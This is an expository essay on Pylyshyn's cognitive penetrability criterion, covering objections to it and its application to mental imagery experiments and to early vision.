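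Someone who accepts autonomy can still doubt that a sensible change always comes from reasoning. A camera takes better pictures in the dark when someone presses the night-setting button, but the shutter hasn't inferred anything. A part of the mind could similarly have two fixed settings, with a single belief acting as the button. Measuring a function under two beliefs cannot rule this out. In Pylyshyn's account, inference is different because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to a conclusion, so changing one belief can have far-reaching and unexpected effects. This is why the trolley in the box experiment is useful. A switch that reacted to "heavy" would still slow the box down when it was on a trolley, and it would take an implausible number of switches to cover the trolley, a steep slope, a strong helper and anything else an experimenter might think of.

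Other critics doubted autonomy itself. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1980) published Pylyshyn's article with 24 commentaries and his response. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked in the title of her commentary whether neuroscience and psychology should divide the labour at all. Her question bears on the second premise. If every type of belief matched one type of brain state, a physical law could link a belief to a change in a basic operation, and the change would not need a separate explanation by content. Pylyshyn accepts that a few mental states may match physical ones in this way, but he denies that most beliefs do. His denial is an empirical claim and could be false.

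### What a result does and does not show

If a function is penetrable, the architecture alone cannot explain it. The function may still have impenetrable parts, and Pylyshyn thinks it must, because nothing could run without basic operations.

Harnad (2005), in *Cohabitation*, recalls that the psychologist Donald Hebb would present the numbers 7 and 2 in his introductory lectures and point out that the students' response depended on whether someone had earlier told them to add, subtract or multiply. Hebb was arguing against behaviourism, but his example also fits the penetrability test. The function from the two digits to the answer is penetrable, since an instruction changes the answer from 9 to 5 or 14. But the instruction may only have determined which procedure the students used, without changing how they add, subtract or multiply.

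Pylyshyn says the first practical difficulty with the test is that a psychologist wants to know about one component but can observe only the behaviour of a whole person, and everyone already agrees that whole persons are penetrable. He replies that any test of a model with several components faces the same difficulty, and that psychologists have developed methods for separating stages.

The box experiment shows how such a method could help. After the news about the lead, the time per metre tripled, which suggests that the belief affected the part of the task that takes longer over longer distances. If the news had only made people more cautious about pressing the key, they would have lost about the same time at every distance, say one second, and the new function would have been f2(d) = 0.5d + 1. The inference assumes that caution does not itself grow with distance, so it needs further evidence,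 as Sternberg's inferences about memory did.

Dresp-Langley (1999) raises this difficulty against Pylyshyn's later claim that early visual processing is impenetrable. She objects that nobody can test the claim, because evidence about the early stages always comes from what people report or do after perception is complete. Pylyshyn is right that indirect evidence is normal in psychology. But Dresp-Langley identifies a real danger, that a defender of the claim can always attribute an awkward result to some other component. This defence is respectable only if the defender names that component and makes another testable prediction about it.

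A second difficulty is that people are not perfectly rational. They forget things they know, overlook relevant facts, lose track of complicated arguments and hold on to beliefs they have good reason to give up. A function may therefore fail to change even though it depends on beliefs. In a ten-minute experiment on the Monty Hall puzzle, many people would hear the right answer and still insist that switching makes no difference. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that their judgement was impenetrable. To infer impenetrability from a lack of change, an experimenter must first show that people accepted the new belief, had it in mind during the task and saw what followed from it.

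Even a truly impenetrable function may not be primitive. Suppose that nothing people believe can alter how they work out the grammar of a sentence. They might still do it in several steps, representing one phrase and then another, in which case the whole analysis would not be one basic operation. A penetrable process could also take constant time. This is why Pylyshyn wants researchers to use both tests. He says that nobody can guarantee in advance that the two will place the boundary at the same level.

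### Transducers

Beliefs affect the body, and events in the world affect beliefs, so explanations in terms of content have to connect with physical explanations somewhere. Pylyshyn describes a baseball player who works out that an opponent is about to steal third base and decides to throw the ball there. The player's knowledge of the game explains the decision. Physiology then explains how the arm moves, and physics explains where the ball goes. The explanation of how the player sees the opponent goes in the reverse order, starting with optics and biochemistry and moving on to inference.

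A *transducer* is the component where the kind of explanation changes. An input transducer turns physical events into symbols, and an output transducer does the reverse. Each is a primitive part of the functional architecture, though its biology may be extremely complicated. Pylyshyn defines transducers by what they do, so a transducer need not be a particular organ or even have a definite location.

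He places two main constraints on input transducers. The input must have a physical description, so a transducer can respond to the wavelength of light but not to something's being an emergency. The response must also depend on the input alone, so the same input must always produce the same symbol, regardless of the transducer's state or the context.

A transducer's output must not depend on context. If it did, the same pattern of light might produce one symbol in someone expecting a friend and another in someone expecting a stranger. We would then have to mention what each person expected in order to explain the symbol, so the transducer itself would need a cognitive explanation. Without these constraints, a theorist could also postulate a transducer for emergencies, or for winning chess moves, and hide all the reasoning inside it.

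Real sense organs do not strictly meet the second constraint. After a few minutes in bright sunlight, the eye responds less to a given light than it did before, so its response depends on its state. One could count the earlier sunlight as part of the input, but it is simpler to require only that beliefs and goals do not affect the response, which is enough for the penetrability argument.

Pylyshyn holds that a transducer must respond to a physical property by producing a symbol that the rest of the system can use. Skin responds to sunlight by darkening, but this is not transduction if the darkening does not supply a symbol to any mental process.

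The psychologist James Gibson held that people pick up what they perceive directly from the world. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that people can pick up very few properties this way and infer the rest. Pylyshyn thinks that anyone who considers every process cognitively penetrable makes Gibson's mistake in the opposite direction. In his view, few thoughts act directly on the body, just as few properties of the world directly produce symbols.

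### Effects that pass through the world

If you believe that your keys are on the kitchen table, you look there and see them. Your belief has rationally affected what you see, but Pylyshyn (1999) does not count this as penetration, because moving your eyes gives the visual system a different input. *Is vision continuous with cognition?* states the condition for penetration in terms of the function that a system computes, which stays the same if the same light would still produce the same result. Pylyshyn treats pupil widening similarly, as a change in the system's sensitivity to light.

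Later philosophers made this restriction part of the definition. Stokes, in *Cognitive penetrability of perception*, requires the influence of thought on perception to be "direct and non-trivial". Gross, in *Cognitive Penetration and Attention*, applies the restriction to attention, which can shift while the eyes stay still. He argues that even if attention acts at every stage of vision, its effects are neither direct nor related to the content of beliefs in the way that Pylyshyn requires.

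The philosopher Georges Rey raised a more general problem in his 1980 commentary. People have learned to alter the reproductive cycle of chickens, other people's feelings and, through surgery, the brain. In each case, someone's beliefs and goals bring about a change that makes sense in light of them. If this is enough for penetrability, then the reproductive cycle of chickens is cognitively penetrable, and so is everything else that people know how to alter.

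Pylyshyn replies with the example of a robot that can replace its own faulty chips with new ones from a storage bin. The program has changed the robot's hardware, and for a good reason. But nobody could predict the new circuit from the program alone, because it also depends on which chips are in the bin and where. If someone had put the wrong chip in the slot, the robot would have reasoned the same way and become a different machine. A full explanation has to include the program, the transducers through which it controls the robot's arm, and the physical facts about the arm and the bin.

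The same reasoning applies when someone decides to take a drug. The drug's effects depend on its chemistry, so someone who takes the wrong pill gets the effects of that pill, whatever they believed it was. The change in the mind does not follow from the content of the decision, so it does not show that the affected processes are penetrable.

This reply works well when something in the world can come between the decision and the result. It is less convincing for a chip whose connections a program can reset by loading a written specification, because the content of the specification does determine the new circuit, at least as reliably as a computer does anything else. Pylyshyn could answer that the specification is a representation, and that the real architecture is the resettable chip, with its fixed way of responding to specifications. The boundary would then be lower than it first appeared,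 and the circuit above it would count as something the program had built.

### Fear, biofeedback and the tax audit

Bodily reactions are harder to dismiss, because a belief can produce them without the person first acting on the world. When people believe they are in danger, their hearts beat faster. Pylyshyn's brief response amounts to saying that heartbeats and reflexes plainly do not follow principles of reasoning.

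A faster heartbeat is useful to someone in danger, who may have to run, so a critic might object that the response is sensible. But the response does not change to suit whatever else the person believes and wants. For example, someone who believes that a slow pulse will win them a prize has a reason to have a slow pulse, yet the excitement may well speed it up.

In *biofeedback*, people watch a display of a process in their own body, such as their pulse or brain waves, and learn to control it to a limited degree. This is a better counterexample than fear because the pulse changes in the direction the person wants. Pylyshyn groups biofeedback with voluntary actions such as stretching out an arm. A goal makes the arm move through an output transducer, but the muscles still respond to nerve signals as they did before. The heart can be understood in the same way. The need for training also counts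 against direct penetration, because if the heart responded to the content of a goal, wanting a slower pulse would be enough to slow it.

In Pylyshyn's most detailed case, you learn that the tax authority is going to audit you. Your stomach produces more acid and your digestion suffers. A belief seems to have acted on a biological process, and one might state as a law that believing an audit is coming increases stomach acid.

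The proposed law fails when other beliefs change. The news would probably not upset people who had kept perfect records, earned nothing that year, or thought that the authority audits people to award prizes for the best-kept books. A law that the belief in an imminent fine causes the acid would be closer, but a very rich person might believe in the fine and not care. Since the effect depends on so many other beliefs, a transducer can't produce it, because a transducer has to respond in the same way every time.

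The explanation that Pylyshyn offers has three stages:

- Chemistry explains how a change in the concentration of acid affects digestion.
- Inference explains how the news, together with beliefs about one's records and savings, leads to a particular kind of mental state.
- A transducer links this kind of state to the acid, either because the state always causes the relevant physical change or because the two coincide.

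On this account, two systems share one location. The digestive system takes in food and acid, but no beliefs, and produces glucose. The larger system does take in beliefs, and it is penetrable because of the reasoning it contains. Whether "digestion" is penetrable therefore depends on which system we mean.

The weak point is the mental state between the belief and its bodily effect. Pylyshyn infers this state from the fact that few beliefs reliably affect the body, and he offers it as a possible explanation without identifying it. The account is plausible if there are only a few such states, perhaps something like dread, but much less plausible if every newly discovered bodily effect requires its own. For example, a person who swallows an inert pill believing it is a painkiller may feel less pain, an effect that matches the content of the belief. Pylyshyn's method could handle this with a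 state of expecting relief. But if very many different expectations each produced their own matching effect, the list of transducers would grow until it no longer restricted anything.

### Is the test circular?

Rey accepted that in his own examples the "paths of influence are [not] of the right sort". This concession leads to a serious objection, which is that the test seems circular. To exclude the chickens and the surgery, a researcher has to know which influences are of the right sort, namely those that work through cognitive processes. But the test was supposed to be how we find out which processes are cognitive.

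Pylyshyn replies that every psychological experiment depends on the same judgement. Experimenters give people instructions and assume that people respond to what the instructions mean, not to how loud or long they are. No one thinks this makes the experiments circular. In most uses of the penetrability test, the researcher changes people's beliefs by giving them different instructions.

This reply defends half of the judgement well, since it shows that we can recognise when someone has acquired a belief by understanding what they were told. It does not show that we can recognise how the belief then affects a particular component. People who are told they are about to get an electric shock understand the words just as well as people who are told a box is heavy, and their hearts speed up because of what the words mean, so the reply does not distinguish the two cases.

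The three-stage explanation of the audit suggests a better answer. If frightening beliefs affect the heart only by releasing a hormone, then the heart should respond in the same way to the same amount of hormone, whether it came from an injection or from fear of an audit or a snake. A researcher can check this without first deciding whether the heart is part of a cognitive process. If beliefs make no difference when the amount of hormone is held constant, the heart's own response is impenetrable, and beliefs act at an earlier stage.

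A critic can point out that every belief is also a physical state of the brain. Perhaps the imagined box slows down because of the brain state that realises the belief that it is heavy, just as the heart speeds up because of the hormone. Pylyshyn would reply that the hormone is a single physical kind that many different fears produce, while the brain states that could realise "the box is heavy" need have nothing physical in common. This reply relies on the autonomy of the semantic level. The test therefore assumes autonomy, and using its results to prove autonomy would be circular.

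Pylyshyn compares his method to the study of grammar, where linguists start from sentences that everyone agrees are well or badly formed and use them to work out rules about which nobody has reliable intuitions. He starts from cases where nearly everyone agrees that beliefs explain what people do, then applies the same standard to the hidden parts of a mental process. He concedes that the distinction must ultimately be judged by whether theories built on it succeed. This answers the charge of circularity, but the test still cannot settle a disagreement with someone who rejects the distinction from the start.

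Harnad accepts much of Pylyshyn's approach but considers the penetrability criterion less successful than Pylyshyn's attack on theories of mental imagery. He thinks sorting processes into cognitive and non-cognitive is closer to taxonomy than to a discovery about how they work. If the brain judges whether two shapes match by a continuous physical process that rotates one of them, that process produces part of what people can do. Harnad sees no reason to deny that it is cognitive just because beliefs can't alter it.

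He is right that the label explains nothing. He also describes the criterion as covering only explicit knowledge, although Pylyshyn's version covers tacit knowledge too. But the claim that a process is impenetrable still predicts that the process will stay the same when people learn something that gives them a reason to respond differently. This prediction can fail. For example, if someone thought that images move at a fixed speed, the prediction would fail when people were told about the lead in the box.

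## Two applications to people: mental images and early vision

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people move objects, or their own attention, around in a mental image. Pylyshyn used the penetrability test to argue that the most famous results come from what people know about the world, not from the architecture of the mind. He later used the same test to argue that beliefs cannot affect a large part of vision.

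### Scanning an imagined map

In 1978 the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser had people memorise a map of a fictional island with seven places on it. People pictured the map and focused on one place. They then heard the name of a second place, imagined a black speck flying straight to it, and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The seven places made 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The average time people took increased almost linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

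Other researchers repeated the finding dozens of times, and most concluded that images have real distances in them, as pictures do. If people stored the map as a set of written notes, there would be no obvious reason for the longer delay, because a note that the lake is 900 metres from the hut is no longer than a note that it is 300 metres away. On Kosslyn's *picture theory*, the mind holds something laid out like a picture and examines it with some of the mechanisms it uses for vision. The speed of scanning would then be a property of the functional architecture.

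Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, describes two experiments he published in 1981 that tested this conclusion. In the first, he and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place. Whenever one light came on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. The distance between the two lights did not affect their response times.

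In the second experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction from another place. To answer, they had to shift their focus to the other place, as in the 1978 experiment, but nobody asked them to imagine the journey. Distance again made no difference to how long they took. If attention could cross an image only at a fixed speed, answers should have taken longer over greater distances in both experiments.

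### Simulating what you know

Pylyshyn attributes the original result to tacit knowledge. When someone asks you to imagine an event, you take this as a request to recreate what it would be like to see it. You know that a speck takes longer to fly further, so you let more time pass before you press the button. If you were asked to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz* and finished in ten seconds, we would conclude that you hadn't done what you were asked, and we wouldn't treat the ten seconds as a measurement of how fast mental imagery runs.

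Suppose people are asked to imagine a yellow filter lying partly over a blue one and to say what colour they see where the two overlap. Real filters would let green light through, but people who don't know how filters combine usually give another answer. People can also imagine the overlap as any colour they like, so the way images store colour cannot be what makes it green. If people learn how filters work, the colour they imagine should change to match, which is the kind of change we look for when testing for penetrability.

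People's mistakes can also reveal the knowledge they are using. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn describes unpublished studies in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by pushing a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Falling objects actually speed up, and without air resistance their weight makes no difference. Pylyshyn expects people to make the same mistakes when they imagine dropping a ball. Such mistakes would be hard to explain if mental images automatically followed the laws of physics.

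Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan objected that people often fail to predict the results of imagery experiments when psychologists describe the experiments to them. Pylyshyn replies that people only need to know what it is like to watch something happen, which they can know without knowing any psychology. The reply is fair, but it makes tacit knowledge harder to detect. If people can't state what they know and their predictions don't count, the only evidence for the knowledge may be the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A researcher then has to change the knowledge and see whether the behaviour changes too.

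Some delays in imagery tasks come from how people's knowledge is organised, rather than from copying the timing of a real event. Roger Shepard and Christine Feng showed people drawings of unfolded paper with arrows on it and asked whether the arrows would meet once the paper was folded. People took longer when the task required more folds. Pylyshyn compares this to finding the fourth letter after M. Most people have to go through N, O and P to reach Q, because they have memorised only which letter comes next. Similarly, people know what one fold does, so they need four steps to work out four folds. Someone who had memorised the results of double folds might need only two. The longer times therefore do not show that people represent the paper with a picture.

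### Mental rotation

In 1971 Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of objects made of blocks and asked whether the drawings showed the same object or mirror images. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a whole image in their heads until it lines up with the other drawing.

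Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, tested this conclusion by timing people on comparisons of different difficulty, without trying to change their beliefs. He showed them a six-line figure and asked whether a three-line figure, shown at an angle of up to 105 degrees to it, was part of it. Some of the three-line figures were "good" parts, whose lines formed a natural group within the larger figure. Others were "poor" parts, whose lines grouped more naturally with lines that had been left out.

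The extra delay for poor parts grew with the angle. If people first turned the whole image and then made the comparison, a harder comparison should have added the same delay at every angle. The apparent speed of rotation was 121 degrees per second for good parts and 54 for poor ones. At these speeds, turning the figure through 105 degrees would take about 0.9 seconds for good parts and 1.9 for poor ones, even though people were supposed to be turning the same larger figure in both cases.

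Only four people took part in this experiment, although each did 512 trials. An earlier experiment with 13 people also found that the speed depended on the figure and usually on the part, but the results were untidy, and the triangles Pylyshyn had expected to be easiest turned out to be the hardest. Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny, by contrast, found that people rotated shapes with 24 corners as fast as shapes with six. Pylyshyn pointed out that they had chosen wrong answers that were all equally similar to the right ones, which probably made all the comparisons equally hard. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing their results.

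Records of eye movements support Pylyshyn. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter found that people doing Shepard and Metzler's task look back and forth between the two drawings, checking one feature after another, so they seem to work through the figure in pieces. Pylyshyn allowed that a basic operation might turn each piece. David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed such an operation, which would rotate one corner at a time.

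Pylyshyn's view of whether beliefs can affect rotation seems to have changed. In the abstract of his 1981 paper, he claims that instructions and the form of the task affect both scanning and rotation, in ways that people's beliefs and goals explain. In 2002 he calls rotation robust and "probably not cognitively penetrable", and attributes rotation times to the task's demands and the limits of working memory. The later view fits the 1979 results better, because a poor part makes the comparison harder without giving people any new belief about how objects turn. If the later view is right, rotation contains several steps even though beliefs cannot change how it works.

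### Scanning without instructions to scan

The experimenters in the 1978 study told people to imagine a moving speck, so critics suspected that people had produced the times they thought the experimenters wanted. In 1983 Margaret Intons-Peterson led some experimenters to expect faster responses with imagined displays than with visible ones, and led others to expect the reverse. The experimenters' expectations affected the response times of the people they tested. Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn replied in 1985 with experiments in which times still rose with distance even when the experimenters expected a different pattern.

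Pylyshyn's explanation does not depend on who was right about this. He thinks people use their knowledge of what seeing is like, and they could do so even if they didn't know what the experimenter hoped to find. So protecting an experiment from the experimenter's expectations does not rule out tacit knowledge.

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker designed a task in 1982 that addresses both worries better. People saw a few dots, which then disappeared. An arrow appeared, and people said whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. The experimenters didn't mention images or scanning, but people still took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow.

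Finke and Pinker also asked people to predict the results. People correctly predicted that greater distances would take longer, but not that the shortest distance would be an exception and take longer than expected. Finke and Pinker argued that the times could not have come from tacit knowledge, since people lacked that knowledge. Pylyshyn replies that the researchers had not expected the exception either, and that it probably had a separate cause, such as the difficulty of attending to things that are close together. His reply addresses the exception, but not why people would imitate a slow scan when nobody had asked for one.

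A later experiment at Harvard made the comparison with vision more exact. Thirty-six people did three versions of the arrow task. In one they remembered the dots, in another the dots stayed on the screen, and in the third the dots and arrow appeared together for only a quarter of a second, leaving a visual trace that fades almost at once. Each extra centimetre added an average of 16, 17 and 14 milliseconds respectively to response times, differences small enough to be due to chance. People who were fast in one version also tended to be fast in the others. In a second experiment, people scanned images formed from long-term memory more slowly than visible dots, but their individual rates on the two tasks were still strongly correlated.

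These results are a serious problem for the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge account. People are unlikely to know their own scanning speed to within a few milliseconds per centimetre, and none of the participants expected distance to matter when the display was so brief. The instructions also told them to answer as quickly as possible, which gave them a reason to skip any delay they could.

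However, the results do not require a picture in the head. Pylyshyn accepts that people can project an image onto a scene in front of them and attend to real places in that scene. In the Harvard task, the arrow and an empty frame stayed on the screen while people answered. They may have moved their ordinary visual attention across a real distance on the screen, from the arrow to where they remembered a dot. This would also explain why the speeds were so similar with and without visible dots.

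### What the test settled about images

The two experiments of 1981 provide good evidence that map-scanning times are penetrable. Whether the times rise with distance depends on what people are trying to do, so a fixed scanning speed cannot be the whole explanation. But the experiments do not show what people scan when they do scan. A map on a computer screen is laid out in space whether you drag the pointer slowly across it or touch a place to jump straight there. The instructions in the imagery experiments may likewise have changed only which procedure people used, as the instruction to add or multiply does in Hebb's example.

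Pylyshyn can answer that the scanning times were supposed to be the evidence for a spatial image. If people produce those times in some tasks but not in others, the times alone no longer support that conclusion. This is right, but it does not show that there is no spatial image.

Kosslyn offered a more cautious version of the theory, in which images need only a "functional" space, like a table of cells in a computer's memory. Neighbouring cells in the table can represent neighbouring points, wherever the computer physically stores them. Pylyshyn objects that a program can read the cells in any order, so the table does not force a scan to pass through the cells in between. A theorist can add a rule requiring it to, but then the rule explains the delay, and a different rule could just as easily fit different data. Distances on a real surface in the brain would not depend on such a rule, but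 researchers would have to find that surface.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge does not fully explain the findings and that facts about the brain are crucial for settling the debate. Some brain-imaging studies have found activity during imagery in the first visual area of the cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina. In his encyclopedia entry *Mental Imagery*, Pylyshyn answers that activity in a visual area does not reveal the form of the representation. He adds that the known maps of space in the visual cortex are flat, while people scan and rotate three-dimensional images as easily as flat ones.

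He also suggests imagining a parallelogram with an identical one directly below it, then joining each corner of the upper one to the matching corner of the lower one. Many people find it hard to say what the result looks like, but anyone who draws the figure sees a box immediately. If a mental image were a display that the visual system could look at, the box should be as obvious in the image as it is on paper.

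None of these arguments about the brain uses the penetrability test. Despite the test, most experts probably still accept some form of the picture theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*. Kosslyn and colleagues complained that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn supported. Pylyshyn calls his position a "null hypothesis": thinking in images uses the same codes and processes as other thinking and differs only in its subject matter. He admits that he does not really believe this, but he thinks nobody has yet explained how else the two kinds of thinking differ.

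### The claim about early vision

In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that what people need and expect affects what they see, even at the lowest levels of vision. His approach, known as the New Look, inspired hundreds of experiments. In one, people saw a broken letter B that could also be read as the number 13. They tended to report whichever they had been expecting, a letter or a number.

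Pylyshyn accepted in 1999 that knowledge affects what people report seeing. He divided the process into three parts and claimed that knowledge cannot affect the middle one:

1. Before early vision, people direct their attention to certain places or properties, and their beliefs and goals can guide it.
2. *Early vision* then works out the shapes and surfaces in front of them, including their arrangement in depth. This part is impenetrable.
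3. After early vision, people identify what they have seen, and can use anything they know to do so.

On this account, early vision can produce the same description of the broken B for everyone who attends to it in the same way. Their expectations then affect whether they take it to be a letter or a number. Recognising a woman as Ms Jones may also depend on knowing where she is likely to be, but computing the shape of her face does not.

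The standard evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but one has fins that spread outwards from its ends and the other has fins that fold back over the line. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even after you have measured both lines and believe that they are equal.

People who see the illusion have fully accepted the new belief, unlike those who resist the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, and they can hold a ruler against the lines while the illusion persists. The experiment tests for *synchronic penetration*, the influence of present beliefs on a process now. Researchers separately study *diachronic penetration*, in which experience reshapes a process over a long time, by comparing people of different ages and cultures.

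One illusion is not enough to show that beliefs never affect any part of early vision, so Pylyshyn looks for other cases where vision ignores relevant information. In one, the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa drew a partly hidden figure between several complete octagons. It would be reasonable to infer that the hidden figure is an octagon too, but people see it continue behind the obstacle as a more complicated, lopsided shape. Vision fills in the missing part without reasoning from all the available evidence.

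Pylyshyn also discusses a man, studied by Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch, who after a stroke could no longer recognise familiar objects, or even his wife's face, by sight. He could still see the features of things, draw objects from memory and recognise them by touch. Sometimes he worked out what an object was from its features, but only slowly. If people normally saw objects by inferring them from features and general knowledge, he should have had everything he needed. His case suggests that vision has a separate stage that puts features together, though Pylyshyn accepts that it does not show whether beliefs can affect that stage.

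### Impenetrability and encapsulation

Pylyshyn's claim is close to one the philosopher Jerry Fodor had made in *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor's (1985) *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* summarises the book's argument by comparing vision with a reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that your friend would never hurt you. The blink involves no inference, and it ignores what you believe about your friend. Fodor argued that psychologists had confused these two properties. Perception does involve inference, because the light reaching the eye is compatible with many scenes, but it can still ignore most of what a person knows, as a reflex does.

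A system is *encapsulated* if it can use only part of the information a person has. Fodor calls such a system a module and compares it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A visual module might contain the assumption that light usually comes from above, and use it to work out whether a shaded patch is a bump or a hollow. It would keep using this assumption even when you knew the lamp was on the floor.

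Pylyshyn treats "encapsulated from cognition" and "cognitively impenetrable" as two ways of saying the same thing about early vision. But the terms have different definitions, and they can come apart:

- Encapsulation concerns the information that a system may use in its inferences. The blink reflex makes no inferences, so there is no restricted set of premises for it to draw on, but it is still impenetrable.
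- Encapsulation can be partial. Fodor requires only that at least some of what a person knows be unavailable to the module. A visual system that could use your beliefs about faces but no others might meet this requirement, yet it would be penetrable by your beliefs about faces.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows directly that vision cannot use at least one relevant belief, and Fodor concludes only this from it. Pylyshyn needs the stronger claim that no belief or goal can rationally change what early vision computes, so a single good counterexample would refute it.

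### Looking for a counterexample

Someone who expects a signal may report it more often without seeing or hearing it any better. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to check whether this has happened, by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Suppose a person reports a light on 70 percent of the trials with a faint light and 30 percent of the trials without one. After we offer a reward for every light detected, the two figures rise to 85 and 50 percent. The standard measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is still about 1.0, so the reward has made the person more willing to say "yes" without improving their ability to tell light from darkness.

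This method cannot locate early vision by itself. If the reward did raise *d′*, the reason might be that the person paid closer attention to the right place before early vision began. Pylyshyn thinks the distinction between sensitivity and readiness to respond is too coarse for his purpose, though he agrees it can be useful with a detailed model of the stages.

A study of colour poses a more direct challenge. In 1965 John Delk and Samuel Fillenbaum cut out shapes of typically red things, such as an apple, a heart and a pair of lips, and asked people to match their colour. People chose a redder match for these shapes than for other shapes cut from the same material. Pylyshyn replies that people may have relied partly on their memory of how red apples usually are. He says the effect of knowledge disappears when people only have to judge whether two patches of light look identical, without separating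 colour from other properties or remembering it.

In 2006 Thorsten Hansen, Karl Gegenfurtner and colleagues reduced the role of memory by asking people to adjust the colour of a picture of a fruit until it looked grey. People made a banana slightly blue, as if cancelling a yellow tint that wasn't there. This is among the best evidence that knowledge of objects affects how they look. But it does not show penetration in Pylyshyn's sense, because the effect might come from an association between shape and colour stored within the visual system. To test penetrability, researchers could teach people that a particular banana had been painted grey, or that a new variety was purple, and check whether their adjustments changed to match the new belief.

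Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many such claims in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) and concluded that none of them had established an effect of thought on seeing. They listed six common pitfalls:

- Researchers look only for results that would confirm the effect, and not for cases where it should disappear.
- They mistake a change in people's judgement for a change in what people see.
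- People guess the purpose of the experiment and respond accordingly.
- The pictures that researchers compare differ in simple properties such as brightness.
- People attend to different places or features.
- The effect is on memory or recognition.

Firestone and Scholl's study of brightness illustrates the first pitfall. Other researchers had found that people who recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker than people who recalled doing something ethical. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment, but had people match the room's brightness to a grey patch instead of rating it with a number. If guilt made everything look darker, it would make the patches look darker too, and the two effects should cancel out. People who recalled an unethical act still chose darker patches, so the difference was probably in how people responded rather than in how the room looked.

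The list is useful because a researcher can test for each pitfall separately. It also shows how many ways there are to explain away a counterexample. The psychologist Philippe Schyns suggested that the filtering done by attention might be part of early vision, in which case beliefs would affect early vision. Pylyshyn answered that he was asking whether any substantial stage of vision is independent of belief, wherever attention turns out to act. There could have been no such stage, or one that contained only the sensors in the eye. His answer keeps the claim from being true by definition only if researchers can show independently that the stage does as much as he says.

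### Two boundaries

Even if Pylyshyn is right that no belief can affect early vision, early vision is not a single primitive operation. His own account gives it a great deal of internal structure. When you look at a line drawing of a cube, you may see first one face and then another as the front, and the apparent sizes of the faces change as the cube appears to flip. Early vision therefore seems to represent some properties of a scene and use them to work out others, and a process that contains such intermediate representations cannot be primitive.

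Fodor had already pointed out that the complexity of a system's inferences and its openness to beliefs are independent properties. The main cases can be arranged as follows:

| Process | Representational steps inside it? | Changes rationally with beliefs or goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking at a finger | No | No |
| Early vision, on Pylyshyn's account | Yes | No |
| Mental rotation, on his later view | Yes | Probably not |
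| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Yes |

The two tests give the same result for the blink and the chess move but different results for early vision and rotation, because timing and evidence of intermediate states reveal smaller steps in processes that beliefs apparently cannot change. A researcher who relies on penetrability alone will therefore count all of early vision as part of the architecture, while one who looks for operations with no representations inside them will count only whatever operations early vision is built from.

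This result is consistent with Pylyshyn's argument for the test, which allows for impenetrable processes that are not primitive. In 2002 he wrote that impenetrability is necessary but not sufficient for attributing a finding to the architecture of imagery (the printed text has "penetrability", but his argument requires the opposite). Yet in his 1999 reply to critics, he had described the test as a way to separate inference from functions that we can treat as essentially "wired in". Early vision is wired in only in the sense that the rest of the mind cannot change how it works.

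Some computer processors have a similar arrangement. A programmer can divide one number by another with a single instruction, which the processor carries out through a series of smaller steps that the programmer cannot change. Division is a basic operation for the programmer, but a procedure that needs explaining for the engineer who designed the processor. A theory of how people reason about what they see could likewise treat early vision as one operation that supplies descriptions of surfaces.

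The comparison works only if reasoning never uses the intermediate results of early vision. The two cases also differ because the steps inside early vision work on representations of edges, surfaces and depth. A theory of vision has to include these steps to be strongly equivalent to the person who sees, even if no belief can alter them. Where the architecture begins therefore depends partly on whether the theory is meant to explain reasoning or seeing.

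## What "fixed" means when practice, growth and culture change the mind

Both of Pylyshyn's tests show what a mind is like when it is tested, but minds change over months and years. A child who couldn't read at four may read without effort at ten, and people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down eventually get used to them. If functional architecture had to stay the same through all such changes, people might have very little of it.

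### The changes Pylyshyn allows

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn calls functional architecture a cognitive "fixed point", meaning that it has to stay the same while we explain changes in people's behaviour by changes in what they believe and want. Physical, chemical and biological causes may still alter it. His examples are infants maturing, people becoming ill or depressed and, more tentatively, long and repetitive practice. He excludes only changes that come from finding something out, because beliefs and inferences are supposed to explain those.

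He compares the effect of practice to running part of a program through an "optimizing compiler". A compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler also rewrites it to do the same job more efficiently. For example, a program might convert hours into seconds by multiplying by 60 to get minutes, then by 60 again. The compiler can replace this with one multiplication by 3,600. The answers stay the same, but the program no longer calculates the number of minutes. Practice might similarly turn a slow, deliberate sequence of thoughts into a single primitive operation with no representational states in the middle.

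You might object that practice depends on beliefs and goals too. A pianist practises scales because she wants to play well, and the skill she acquires is the one she wanted. Her goal seems to have changed her operations in a rational way.

A defender of Pylyshyn can answer that the goal explains why she practises, but what she repeats determines which skill she gets. If the child whose subtraction has no step for borrowing does hundreds of problems this way, the method will probably become fast and automatic, even though the child wants to get the right answers. But a child who finds out that the method is wrong has a reason to stop using it straight away.

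### A skill as an operation or as a memory

For Newell and colleagues, by contrast, the architecture has a "primary, permanent, or originating character", and a learned skill is part of what a person has in memory.

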